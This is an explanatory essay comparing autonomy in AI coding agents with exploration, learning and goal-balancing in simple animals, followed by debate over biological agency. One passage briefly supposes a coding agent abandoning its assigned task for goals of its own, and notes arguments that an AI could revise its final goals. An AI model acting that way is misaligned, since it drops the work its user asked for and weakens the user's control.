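# Autonomous behaviour in AI agents: exploration, adaptation through experience, and several goals at once

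## What autonomous behaviour means

An agent behaves autonomously when it chooses its own actions based on what it perceives and needs, without step-by-step instructions. Biologists study this behaviour in animals as they feed, hide, mate and investigate their surroundings. Engineers study it in robots and, increasingly, in software. In software, an "autonomous" AI system is usually a program that can operate a computer on its own for some time.

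Many researchers hold that AI systems, however well they carry out the tasks people give them, lack the flexible autonomy of a worm or a fly. Flexible autonomy means exploring, adapting through experience and pursuing several goals at different time scales, without a task set from outside. Task performance is how well a system reaches a goal that someone else has set and scored. A system could excel at set tasks and still have little flexible autonomy, and researchers disagree about how far that describes today's AI.

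### A mouse and a coding agent

*NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay in The Transmitter on what AI researchers could learn from animals, gives the example of a mouse that raids a pantry night after night for several weeks. We can compare this mouse with a coding agent that has one bug to fix. Coding agents are programs built on a language model. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026), they take a task in ordinary language, read a project's code, edit files, run commands and check their own work.

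The mouse and the coding agent are both agents in the textbook sense of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition is minimal, and philosophers dispute whether software acts in any fuller sense. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, argues that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, because people readily see agency even in moving geometric shapes. Inner structure alone cannot settle it either, because a test modelled on humans or animals may exclude systems that are merely built differently. The minimal definition is enough for comparing the mouse with the coding agent.

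A policy is the fixed or learned rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it perceives. A goal is a state the agent acts to bring about or keep. A task is a goal that someone else sets, along with a way to tell whether the agent has reached it.

| | Mouse in the pantry | Coding agent with one bug |
|---|---|---|
| What it perceives | Smells, sounds, tastes, its own hunger | The bug report, file contents, the output of commands |
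| What it can do | Run, hide, gnaw, eat, carry food away | Open and edit files, run programs and tests |
| Policy | Partly inherited, partly learned in this pantry | The model's response to the text in front of it |
| Goals | Food, water, safety, a nest, mates | Code in which the bug no longer occurs |
| Source of the goals | Needs that evolution shaped | The user who reported the bug |
| End point | Death | Passing tests, or a user who calls a halt |

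In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, describes an environment that sends the agent one number at each time step. The agent's goal is to maximise the total over the long run. For the bug, the designer might award one point when the tests pass. The chapter treats the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the agent's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will.

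A single number can cover more than one need. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot earns 1 for each empty can it collects but loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The designer has set the exchange rate between cans and battery in advance, whereas nobody has set one for the mouse between a mouthful of flour and the chance of meeting the cat.

These rewards are extrinsic, meaning the designer or the environment gives them for reaching an outside goal. An intrinsic reward is a score the agent computes from its own experience, such as how much it has just learned. A drive is an internal variable, such as hunger, that pushes the agent to act until the variable returns to its preferred level.

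### Maes's definition and the three abilities

The definition in Pattie Maes's *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (1994) fits the mouse closely and the coding agent only in part. The paper reviewed a movement in AI that had begun around 1985 and drew on ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Maes defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of time-dependent goals in a complex, dynamic environment. The goals may be end states to reach, a reward to maximise or internal needs to keep within bounds. An agent is autonomous if it decides for itself how to turn what it senses into actions that serve its goals, and adaptive if it gets better at achieving them with experience.

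Maes contrasted this with the AI of the day, such as programs for chess or medical diagnosis. A human operator gave these programs one problem at a time, and they did nothing in between. An autonomous agent has to decide for itself which problem to deal with next, often with several conflicting goals. The coding agent falls between the two descriptions. It acts directly on the files, as Maes's agents act on their surroundings, but a person gives it a single problem, and it stops when that problem is solved.

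Maes identified two research problems: how an agent chooses among several changing goals, and how it learns from experience. Maes counted the choice between a familiar action and an untried one as part of learning, but exploration is better treated as a third ability, because an agent can learn from whatever happens to it without ever seeking out new information.

Exploration is acting to gain information while giving up some immediate payoff. Wild rats explore unfamiliar food. According to *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, the rat stretches its neck towards the food, sniffs, takes a small sample and moves away. It eats more later if no harm follows, and avoids the food if it falls ill within several hours. A pantry mouse also explores when it nibbles a new packet while a familiar bag of flour stands open beside it. Moving at random is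 not exploration. Hadi (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, reports a talk in which Keller, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that an artificial agent trained only to be as unpredictable as possible produces noise. A coding agent that adds print statements to a program to see where a bug arises is also exploring, because it puts effort into gaining information, but it does so only to fix the bug. This does not show whether it would investigate anything if no task made the information useful.

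Adaptation through experience is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by what happened to that agent. In *Wood mouse feeding effort and decision-making*, Hernández, Navarro-Castilla and Barja (2019) put toasted corn in small plastic bottles inside live traps in a forest near Madrid. They left the bottles open for three nights and closed for the next three. Among mice caught for the first time, 40.5% bit the bottle, compared with 75.9% of those caught before, which also gnawed larger holes. The effect of recapture remained after the researchers accounted for whether the bottle was open or closed. Some of the effect may still be due to temperament, since a bold mouse could be both more willing to gnaw and easier to catch twice.

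A coding agent that tries one fix, sees the test fail and tries another has changed its behaviour, but this does not count as adaptation through experience if the agent makes the same mistake in a new session. Storing past events is not enough either. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes recalling an earlier event from acting better because of it, and criticises many existing tests for checking only recall.

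The remaining ability is pursuing several goals at different time scales. A time scale is how long a goal or a memory lasts, from seconds to a lifetime. Escape occupies a mouse for seconds, hunger for hours, and breeding for weeks. These goals compete, and *Need-based prioritization of behavior* (Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues, 2019) tested hunger in mice against mating and territorial aggression. A mouse shows this ability when it drops a crumb at a noise, hides, and comes back for the crumb once the house is quiet, because the urgent goal interrupts the slower one without erasing it. A coding agent does not show it by dividing its work into reproducing the bug, finding the cause, patching it and running the tests, because these are all steps towards one goal and end when it does.

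Goals can be hard to infer from behaviour, even in mice. Hernández and colleagues put fox faeces beside half the traps, expecting the smell to make the mice more cautious. The mice bit 67.5% of the bottles near the fox smell and 50% of the others. The researchers suggest that the traps may have sheltered the mice while they ate, or that stress triggered the biting.

### Three things under one word

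Every definition of an AI agent includes autonomy, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), yet the field has no standard way to classify or measure it. This is partly because people use the word to mean acting without supervision, working for a long time on a set task, or choosing and revising one's own goals.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator (least autonomous) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (most autonomous). The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a coding agent ask permission before every edit or let it run to the end, without changing its skill at fixing bugs. An agent that can only do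 arithmetic may be highly autonomous in this sense if it runs all day unsupervised. The scale does not apply to the mouse, because it has no user.

Companies tend to measure how long an agent works on its own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI models, including sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and reports that Claude Code now works on its own for longer. That matters to people who rely on such an agent, but a coding agent that spends nine hours on a bug is still pursuing the user's original goal at the end.

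Keller's definition concerns the goals themselves. In the talk that Hadi reports, autonomy is the capacity to act from internal states as well as external ones and to switch between them as conditions change, whereas an automaton only turns inputs into outputs. The mouse meets this definition whenever it stops feeding to look for a mate. A coding agent would meet it if it put the bug aside because something else in the project had come to matter more, but most users would consider that a fault. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* opposes full autonomy as a general aim because the person in charge would lose control.

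### Weak and strong autonomy

*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) defines weak autonomy as the ability to choose and carry out actions by one's own judgement in pursuit of goals that others have defined. Strong autonomy is the ability to set one's own goals and values and act on them. Yamada takes the distinction from the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig observes that engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it picks its own course of action, although its purpose stays fixed. For philosophers since Kant, autonomy has meant the capacity to "give oneself the law", which includes deciding one's own goal. On this view, ordinary reinforcement learning gives only weak autonomy, because designers write the reward beforehand, however good the agent becomes at earning it.

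Writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have mostly thought that a machine could not have the strong kind of autonomy. They argue that an agent that judges every action by its final goal will see changing that goal as a bad move, because the change would not serve its current goal. Totschnig replies that this argument rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals and values are, and that a system with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well come to revise its final goal. Totschnig claims only that such a system is possible, not that anyone can build it today.

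The mouse fits neither category well. Nobody gives it a task, so it has more than weak autonomy. But it cannot decide to stop needing food, and under Totschnig's standard an agent with a predetermined and unchangeable purpose is not autonomous. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) argue in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous agent needs the right kinds of goals and the ability to select among them, but does not need to create new ones. Flexible autonomy is closest to this view. Evolution gave the mouse its hunger and fear, and the mouse decides from minute to minute which of them to act on.

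*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a rival criterion, under which an agent is autonomous if nobody keeps authority over how it pursues its goals, regardless of where those goals came from. A coding agent that invents its own projects is a delegate if its owner can cancel them, but an agent whose owner writes its goals and then gives up all power to change them is autonomous. The criterion is useful for determining who answers to whom, but it is a poor test of ability because two agents could behave identically for years and still be classified differently.

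### Weights, memory and harness

Whether a coding agent has an ability can also depend on which of its parts one counts. At its centre is a neural network, and learned numbers called weights determine the network's output. Developers usually freeze the weights once the system is in use, so the agent's experience after that doesn't change the network. As Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) put it in *Learning on the Job*, an agent that resolves a difficult request today "starts from zero" when the request comes back.

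An agent can get round this with external memory, writing notes or files and reading them later while its weights stay the same. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that built the memory system they tested, gave agents 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each. With notes drawn from corrections after failures, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% of attempts. Each correction contained the verified solution to a task that the agent then met again, so much of this gain may come from remembering answers. A second model, Mistral Large, reached 1.6 times its baseline when told only whether it had succeeded, which is closer to the feedback an animal gets when it tries something.

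The harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Macedo lists four necessary parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools; management of the text the model can see; and controls such as limits and checks. Without the loop, the model answers once and stops. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update to the harness can change what an agent does while the model stays the same. Developers also now train leading models inside particular harnesses, which is why *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) treats the harness as part of the agent's behaviour. When a coding agent fails to explore or remember, the fault may therefore lie in the harness, which developers can change without retraining the model.

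### The claim in question

Critics often make a single overall judgement that AI systems lack autonomy. Nayebi (2026), in *Using Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence*, lists autonomy and lifelong learning among the abilities of animals and humans that engineers have yet to build into AI. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes current systems as dependent on outside instructions and poor at starting to explore, reordering their priorities or pursuing objectives of their own. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, attributes AI's shortcomings partly to inadequate learning and partly to the inability to interact with the physical world. A mouse has an advantage in physical interaction because it is an embodied agent, one that senses and acts through a physical or simulated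 body.

These verdicts combine abilities that an agent could have separately. An agent with good external memory might adapt but never explore, and one that explores readily might drop every goal except the latest. Do simple animals have all three abilities, and which of the three do machines lack?

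## How simple organisms explore, learn and balance needs

Biologists have looked for these abilities in organisms much simpler than a mouse. They have closely studied the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the fruit fly and the young zebrafish. The bacterium has no nervous system, the worm has 302 neurons, and the fly and the young fish each have on the order of 100,000.

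### A bacterium with a four-second memory

*E. coli*, a human gut bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre across, swims by rotating about six thin helical filaments. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes the two movements this produces. When the filaments turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path, called a run, for about one second on average. When they turn clockwise, they work separately and the cell tumbles almost on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then runs again in a new, more or less random direction.

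Berg and Douglas Brown measured these movements in 1972 with a microscope that automatically follows single cells, according to BioNumbers' *Run-twiddle analysis of mutants swimming in a homogeneous, isotropic medium*. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces two of their tracks. A normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, while a mutant that cannot follow chemicals made a single run in 7.2 seconds.

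Chemotaxis is the movement of cells towards or away from chemicals. When an *E. coli* cell happens to swim towards a higher concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid serine, its straight runs get longer. The cell cannot steer, but it drifts towards the source because it spends more time swimming towards higher concentrations than away from them.

To do this, the cell must detect whether the concentration is rising. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated why it would struggle to do so by comparing the concentrations at its front and back. In a gradient that bacteria readily follow, the concentration differs by only one part in 10,000 between the two ends of a cell two micrometres long. At a concentration where chemotaxis still works, a small volume of fluid near either end holds only about 60 attractant molecules. That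 number varies by chance by about √60, or roughly 8 molecules, far more than the difference the cell would need to detect.

A bacterium could also detect a gradient by comparing the present concentration with the recent past, rather than comparing the concentrations at its two ends. Macnab and Koshland tested this with *Salmonella typhimurium*, a close relative of *E. coli*, by mixing the bacteria into a new serine concentration within about 200 milliseconds. The new solution was uniform, so a cell comparing its two ends would have detected no difference. After a jump from no serine to 0.76 millimolar, the bacteria swam unusually smoothly, and the effect of some increases lasted up to five minutes. After a drop from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled often and moved erratically for about 12 seconds. Bacteria that were mixed without a change in concentration swam normally. Two observers who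 did not know which change the bacteria had undergone identified all 15 test cases correctly.

Later experiments, which Berg reviews, measured how far back the comparison reaches. Researchers fixed a cell to glass by the stub of one filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and released a brief pulse of attractant from a pipette. The fraction of time the motor turned counterclockwise rose for about one second, fell below its normal level for another three, and then returned to normal. If R(s) is the strength of this response s seconds after a pulse, and c is the concentration at the cell, then the shift in the motor's behaviour at time t is proportional to

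∫ R(s) · c(t − s) ds, taken from s = 0 to s = 4 seconds.

R is positive for the first second and negative for the next three, and the positive and negative areas are equal. At any constant concentration, the two parts cancel and the shift is zero. If the concentration has been rising steadily, the positive part multiplies the higher, more recent values, so the shift is positive and the cell keeps running. In simulations from 2025, *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* still uses a response function with a memory of about four seconds and no net response to a constant level.

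The four-second memory is chemical. One enzyme, CheR, adds small methyl groups to the cell's receptors and another, CheB, removes them. Mutants that lack both enzymes lose the second, negative part of the response. Methylation lags behind the concentration, so it reflects conditions a few seconds earlier. The same process also returns receptor activity to its earlier level once the surroundings stop changing, which Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008) modelled in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*.

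Biologists call this resetting "adaptation", but it is nearly the opposite of adaptation through experience, because it returns the cell to its earlier behaviour. The effect of a normal stimulus is gone after about four seconds. A longer memory would help little, because collisions with water molecules turn a cell by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds, so the cell would be averaging over directions it no longer faces.

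It is harder to tell whether the bacterium explores. It has to move to learn anything about the gradient, and it keeps moving where no attractant is present. But it gathers information on the same runs that take it to food, and nothing in these experiments shows it giving up food to find out more. It also falls short of pursuing several goals at once. *E. coli* responds to amino acids, sugars, oxygen and various repellents, but it responds to a mixture as it would to one equivalent stimulus. All the chemicals affect the same choice between running and tumbling, over the same few seconds.

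A sceptic can go further and say that the bacterium only follows a fixed rule, and Berg's simulation of such a rule gives good grounds for this. Each simulated cell computes the weighted comparison above. If the result is negative, the cell ignores it and draws a random run length from a distribution with a mean of one second. If the result is positive, it draws from a distribution with a longer mean. Over ten simulated minutes, 100 cells drifted up the gradient at 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8% of their swimming speed. Berg writes that a simulated track on a screen gives the impression of "a bloodhound following a scent".

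Unpredictability is weak evidence of autonomy. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, correctly objects that chemotaxis cannot be fully predicted from the stimuli alone. But Berg's simulated cell is also unpredictable, because it draws its runs at random, even though it follows a fixed rule.

### A worm that passes up food

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long that eats bacteria. On a patch of food it alternates between two states, roaming and dwelling. According to *Sensory neurons couple arousal and foraging decisions in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roaming worm moves fast with few turns, and a dwelling worm moves slowly and turns often. A worm may also stop moving altogether when it is full, stressed or moulting. These states can last from minutes to hours, longer than anything in chemotaxis, but *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*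 stresses that animals can still switch when the context changes.

Ben Arous, Laffont and Chatenay (2009), in *Molecular and Sensory Basis of a Food Related Two-State Behavior*, found that food concentration tightly controls how worms divide their time between roaming and dwelling, and that past nutrition also affects this. Sensory neurons in the head prolong roaming, whereas dwelling depends on an internal signal of how nourishing the food is. The review *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis* reports that worms that have gone hungry dwell more even after they return to food, and that worms that have eaten better bacteria are more likely to reject a mediocre kind.

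The clearest evidence of exploration comes from worms that find food and move on. Earlier work described a worm on a patch of food as choosing whether to stay or leave, and found that it leaves sooner when the food is poor. *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans* (2025) reports experiments with worms placed among small, scattered, dilute patches of bacteria. The researchers used statistical models to estimate whether a worm had sensed each patch and, if so, whether it stopped to feed. The worms rejected several patches and kept searching before they began to feed on later ones. In their model, the change from rejecting to feeding depends on what the worm senses, how full it is and how dense the recent patches were. The researchers tested its predictions on hungry worms, worms among patches of different densities and mutants with faulty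 senses.

Passing up food while searching for something better fits the definition of exploration, because the worm misses meals by doing so. A worm that failed to notice thin patches would behave much the same way, so the estimate of whether worms sense the patches is needed to tell the two cases apart. Foraging theory also gives a reason for the behaviour. According to an earlier version of the study, the theory predicts that an animal should always refuse poor patches if rich ones are common enough, but a worm has to explore to learn how common they are.

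Ecologists have a standard rule for the related decision of when to leave a patch of food, the marginal value theorem. In *Inversion of pheromone preference optimizes foraging in C. elegans*, worms fed on a small patch that took about five hours to run out. Some left at the start and others stayed until nothing remained. Worms that left could then choose between two spots, one of which held pheromones, the chemicals worms use to detect each other. Early leavers went towards the pheromones and late leavers avoided them, which makes sense if the late leavers had learned to associate the smell of a crowd with an empty patch.

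*An oxytocin-dependent social interaction between larvae and adult C. elegans* reports that adult worms take account of their own well-fed young, as well as food, when they decide whether to leave a patch.

In *A Circuit for Navigation in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2005), Jesse Gray, Joseph Hill and Cornelia Bargmann described how a worm searches in two stages after it is removed from food. For roughly the first 15 minutes, it turns often and stays near where it last ate. After that it turns less and less and travels further away. This search lasts more than a hundred times as long as the bacterium's memory. It also follows a different logic, because the worm behaves as if food is probably close by and then, as minutes pass without any, as if it is not. This too could be a fixed programme that starts when food is lost and runs down like a timer.

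Fixed programmes cannot so easily explain how the worm adapts through experience. Some of the bacteria it eats make it ill, and it can learn to avoid their smell. In *Pathogenic Bacteria Induce Aversive Olfactory Learning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, also from 2005, Yun Zhang, Hang Lu and Bargmann gave worms a choice between the smells of a harmful strain and a harmless one. Worms with several hours' experience of the harmful strain avoided its smell, and worms without that experience did not. The two groups had the same genes and sensed the same odours when they chose, so the difference in behaviour came from their past experience.

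The evidence in the worm is weaker for pursuing several goals than for the other two abilities. Hunger, the quality of the food, other worms and illness all affect its behaviour, but most of these experiments concern how the worm meets its need for food. The mechanisms are partly known. A 2026 review, *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions through biogenic amine-mediated modulation*, describes how serotonin, a signalling chemical, promotes dwelling when one type of neuron releases it and roaming when another does. Mutants roam more if they cannot make serotonin.

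### A fly with conflicting needs

*Convergent multi-modular architecture for adaptive learning in Drosophila and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviews how learning physically changes the fruit fly brain. Flies are born with a tendency to approach the smell of food and avoid the smell of predators, and they can also learn to associate an odour with reward or punishment. This learning takes place in the mushroom body, a brain structure with about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. An odour activates about 5% of these cells. If reward or punishment comes with the odour, other neurons release dopamine, which changes the strength of the connections from the active Kenyon cells to the neurons that drive approach or avoidance.

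Only a few of a fly's Kenyon cells respond to each odour, so new learning disturbs few old memories. One type of Kenyon cell mainly serves short-term memory, a second helps to stabilise memories, and a third serves long-term memory, so the fly can keep memories for different lengths of time. This learning directly changes the fly's neural connections, and it meets the definition of adaptation through experience more fully than anything in the bacterium.

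Fruit flies also show how an animal chooses between conflicting needs. *A Neuronal Mechanism Controlling the Choice between Feeding and Sexual Behaviors in Drosophila* (Cheriyamkunnel et al., 2021) reports that when male flies deprived of both food and females were offered both, they fed before courting. Changing the quality of the food or the state of the fly shifted this choice. The researchers traced it to tyramine, a chemical that signals satiety. Tyramine inhibits neurons that promote feeding and activates neurons that start courtship, so hunger makes a fly more likely to feed and less likely to court. The sight or taste of nourishing food has the opposite effect to tyramine on these neurons.

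Courtship can reduce sleep. *Identification of Octopaminergic Neurons That Modulate Sleep Suppression by Male Sex Drive*, a 2017 paper by Daniel Machado and colleagues, reports that male fruit flies housed with females sleep less. Silencing a small set of neurons weakened this effect and impaired mating. Activating the same neurons made males sleep less even when they were alone.

Four neurons help flies balance hunger and thirst. *Coupled Sensing of Hunger and Thirst Signals Balances Sugar and Water Consumption*, a 2016 paper by Nicholas Jourjine and colleagues, reports that these neurons respond both to a hormone signalling low nutrients and to the concentration of the fly's body fluids. Activating them made flies take more sugar and less water, and silencing them had the opposite effect.

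These experiments show that a fly has several drives and that its choice between them depends on its internal state. The drives also work on different time scales, since a courtship lasts minutes and hunger builds up over hours. But the experiments tested one pair of needs at a time, in small chambers, usually over hours. They do not show that a fly returns to an interrupted goal, as the mouse in the pantry returns to its crumb. A fly that starts courting after a meal may just be responding to the female in front of it.

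In 2023 Brezovec and colleagues recorded activity across the brains of walking flies and found that it weakly predicted a turn between 15 and 8 seconds before the fly made it. A bacterium's motor depends on only the last four seconds, so being able to partly predict a fly's turn 15 seconds ahead suggests a slower internal process. The finding does not show what that process is for. A fly that tends to keep turning the same way for a while would produce a similar prediction without any goal, and the weak prediction leaves most of the turn unexplained. The result shows neither exploration nor learning, but it counts against the idea that flies move only when something outside prompts them.

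### A fish that gives up

A larval zebrafish tries to hold its place in moving water. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (2019), Yu Mu and colleagues tested what happens when these efforts fail. They paralysed the fish, read its attempts to swim from the nerves in its tail, and projected a moving pattern around it. Normally the pattern shifted whenever the fish tried to swim, as a riverbed would appear to. When the researchers cut this link, so that the fish's efforts had no visible effect, it stopped trying after tens of seconds and stayed passive for about as long before trying again.

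Whole-brain recordings revealed two groups of cells that might explain this. The first group, neurons that release noradrenaline, fired specifically when a swimming attempt failed. The second group, radial astrocytes, are a type of glia, which are brain cells other than neurons. Calcium inside these astrocytes, a sign of their activity, rose with each failed attempt.

Destroying the noradrenaline neurons or the astrocytes made the fish less likely to give up, and activating them artificially stopped the fish from swimming. The astrocytes therefore help to make the fish give up, probably by adding up failures until the total reaches a threshold. The recordings alone could not have shown this, because the astrocytes might equally have been responding to the fish's decision to stop.

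Unlike the bacterium, the fish changes its behaviour because of its own recent failures. This is not adaptation through experience, however, because the passive state ends within tens of seconds. The researchers suggest that passivity saves energy, so the experiment may also show a conflict between holding position and saving energy, though they did not vary how much energy the fish had. The fish may try again after a pause to find out whether swimming works again, which would be exploration, but the experiment does not rule out that the astrocytes simply recover. Researchers have built models to fit both the fish and the fly results.

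### The dispute over biological agency

Researchers have found a mechanism in each of these organisms, often down to particular cells or enzymes. Some biologists and philosophers still say that the organisms have agency. In 2022, Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. By this definition, all organisms have agency, including *E. coli*.

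In *Biological agency* (Journal of Evolutionary Biology, 2025), James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, and Richard Gawne reject the idea that organisms are agents. They accept that organisms behave as if they had goals, but attribute this to natural selection. Bacteria that drifted towards food left more descendants, which inherited this behaviour. Biochemistry explains how the behaviour works. DiFrisco and Gawne think these two explanations leave nothing for agency to explain. They make an exception for humans, who can invent goals unrelated to survival, such as those of a sport.

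Their main argument is that people can report their goals, but observers must infer the goals of other organisms from behaviour, and any behaviour fits many goals. If a stem cell fails to develop and dies, for example, its behaviour does not show whether dying was its goal. Defining a goal as any stable end point would absurdly make death a goal of every animal. Saying that a wound heals because the organism pursues healing does not predict when healing will fail, and no experiment can add or remove agency to see what changes. An experimenter can perturb a protein or a behaviour, but cannot perturb "the whole organism" without perturbing its parts.

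DiFrisco and Gawne apply the same argument to *E. coli*, which switches on a set of genes for digesting lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is present. They describe this as a system with two stable states, though one could call it a decision. Heated fluids also jump between stable patterns of flow, and no one credits them with agency. DiFrisco and Gawne also don't accept that agency comes in degrees all the way down to bacteria. They point out that an ability can be entirely absent in an ancestor, as flight was in the wingless ancestors of birds.

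In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that critics of the concept of agency have made a category error. He compares agency to photosynthesis and the melting of ice, which we still name as phenomena even though molecules explain them. Natural selection produced vision, but explaining how vision works still requires optics and neuroscience. Ball thinks agency should also be explained through mechanisms, and he concedes that some of its defenders have claimed much more.

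Ball gives the example of a hungry fox that sees a hare. Natural selection has disposed foxes to chase hares, but this fox may not be hungry enough, may have cubs to guard, or may judge the chase too dangerous. Whatever the fox does, one can call it adaptive afterwards, so adaptation alone does not predict what it will do. For Ball, a theory of agency would have to explain how an animal sets priorities among its immediate goals and resolves conflicts between them.

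In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) say that a system has a goal whenever tools such as control theory or behavioural science help people to predict and control it. They cite an experiment in which a stimulus during the first 24 hours set off the regrowth of a vertebrate's leg over a year and a half. They argue that researchers who treat tissue as able to solve problems will find such triggers sooner than those who try to manage every cell. This approach makes claims about goals testable, but Levin and Resnik also count a household thermostat as an agent, so their criterion cannot distinguish a fly from a simple control device.

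Others ask whether the word "agency" adds anything, even if the phenomenon is real. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), says that agency often seems "no more than a fancy synonym" for the familiar ability to respond differently in different conditions. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientific concept of agency must have a place among the causes that science recognises and must be indispensable to explanations. *Is Life Just Different?* is sympathetic to agency but acknowledges that there is no proper theory of it yet.

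On present evidence, DiFrisco and Gawne have the stronger argument about explanation. Researchers studying flies have already done what Ball asks of a theory of agency, at least for pairs of needs. They have shown which signals make flies favour feeding over courtship, and have changed the flies' choice by changing those signals. They did this by studying hunger, tyramine and particular neurons, without using a general concept of agency. Ball is right, however, that natural selection does not tell us what a given fly will do next. To predict that, biologists have to measure how the fly explores, what it has learned and which of its needs is currently strongest.

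## Explanations of why animals are autonomous and machines are said not to be

Researchers who think machines lack flexible autonomy disagree about why. Some point to the living body, some to evolution, and some to the way engineers separate learning from acting. Other researchers think nothing essential is missing and that more capable models will close any remaining gap.

One way to compare these explanations is to ask what each predicts about an imaginary case. A language model with frozen weights and a file for notes controls a robot in an unfamiliar simulated house for a month. Nobody gives the model a task, and it will keep running regardless of what it does.

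### A body that must keep itself alive

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. A system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be an active source of its interaction with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that interaction by norms that arise from its own organisation (normativity).

Gas in a container meets none of the three conditions. It isn't an individual, because only the container holds it together. A person shaking with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor doesn't follow any of the person's own norms. A kitten needs to stay warm, but when its mother warms it, she is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because it builds and repairs itself, powers its own movement, and stays alive partly by swimming to food.

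Interactional asymmetry is hard to define, because a body and its surroundings always affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues reject a definition based on who supplies the energy, since a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence also fail, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it look almost the same in the air. Their solution uses S for the state of the system and E for the state of its environment:

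dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Q is the set of conditions that govern the interaction, and p is the part of them that the system can change. The first two equations treat the system and its environment alike. The third does not, because the system changes p during some interval T. For example, a diver who jumps off a rock changes the conditions from standing to free fall, and gravity then causes almost all of the motion.

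The norms arise because a living cell falls apart unless it keeps taking in matter and energy. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whether or not anyone observes it. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. By that standard, an agent that pursues only extrinsic reward is not one either.

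They claim that an agent must have something of its own at stake. Being alive is sufficient for agency on their definition but not necessary, and they suggest that a robot might one day have a self-sustaining network of habits that it has to act to preserve.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. A language model lacks individuality because it does not produce or maintain itself, and it lacks norms of its own because its norms come from an error function that its developers chose. It partly fails on asymmetry because it acts only in response to a prompt. They accept that memory, planning and tools can make a model less reactive, but not that they give it individuality or norms of its own. On this view, nothing that happens in the house matters to the robot, even if it explores and takes notes.

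Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a stronger claim, that organisms do things no algorithm can. They begin with affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a holder for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, because new ones appear as agents acquire new goals and abilities. We also cannot deduce one use from another. For example, the fact that the block is heavy enough to hold down paper does not imply that its corners can crack coconuts.

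Roli and colleagues define an algorithm as any computation that a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can perform. They argue that every algorithm works by deduction from a predefined stock of objects, properties and rules, which they call its ontology. A planning program could work out that an engine block can open coconuts if its ontology recorded that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But then its designers would already have supplied the use, and without those entries the program could not find it.

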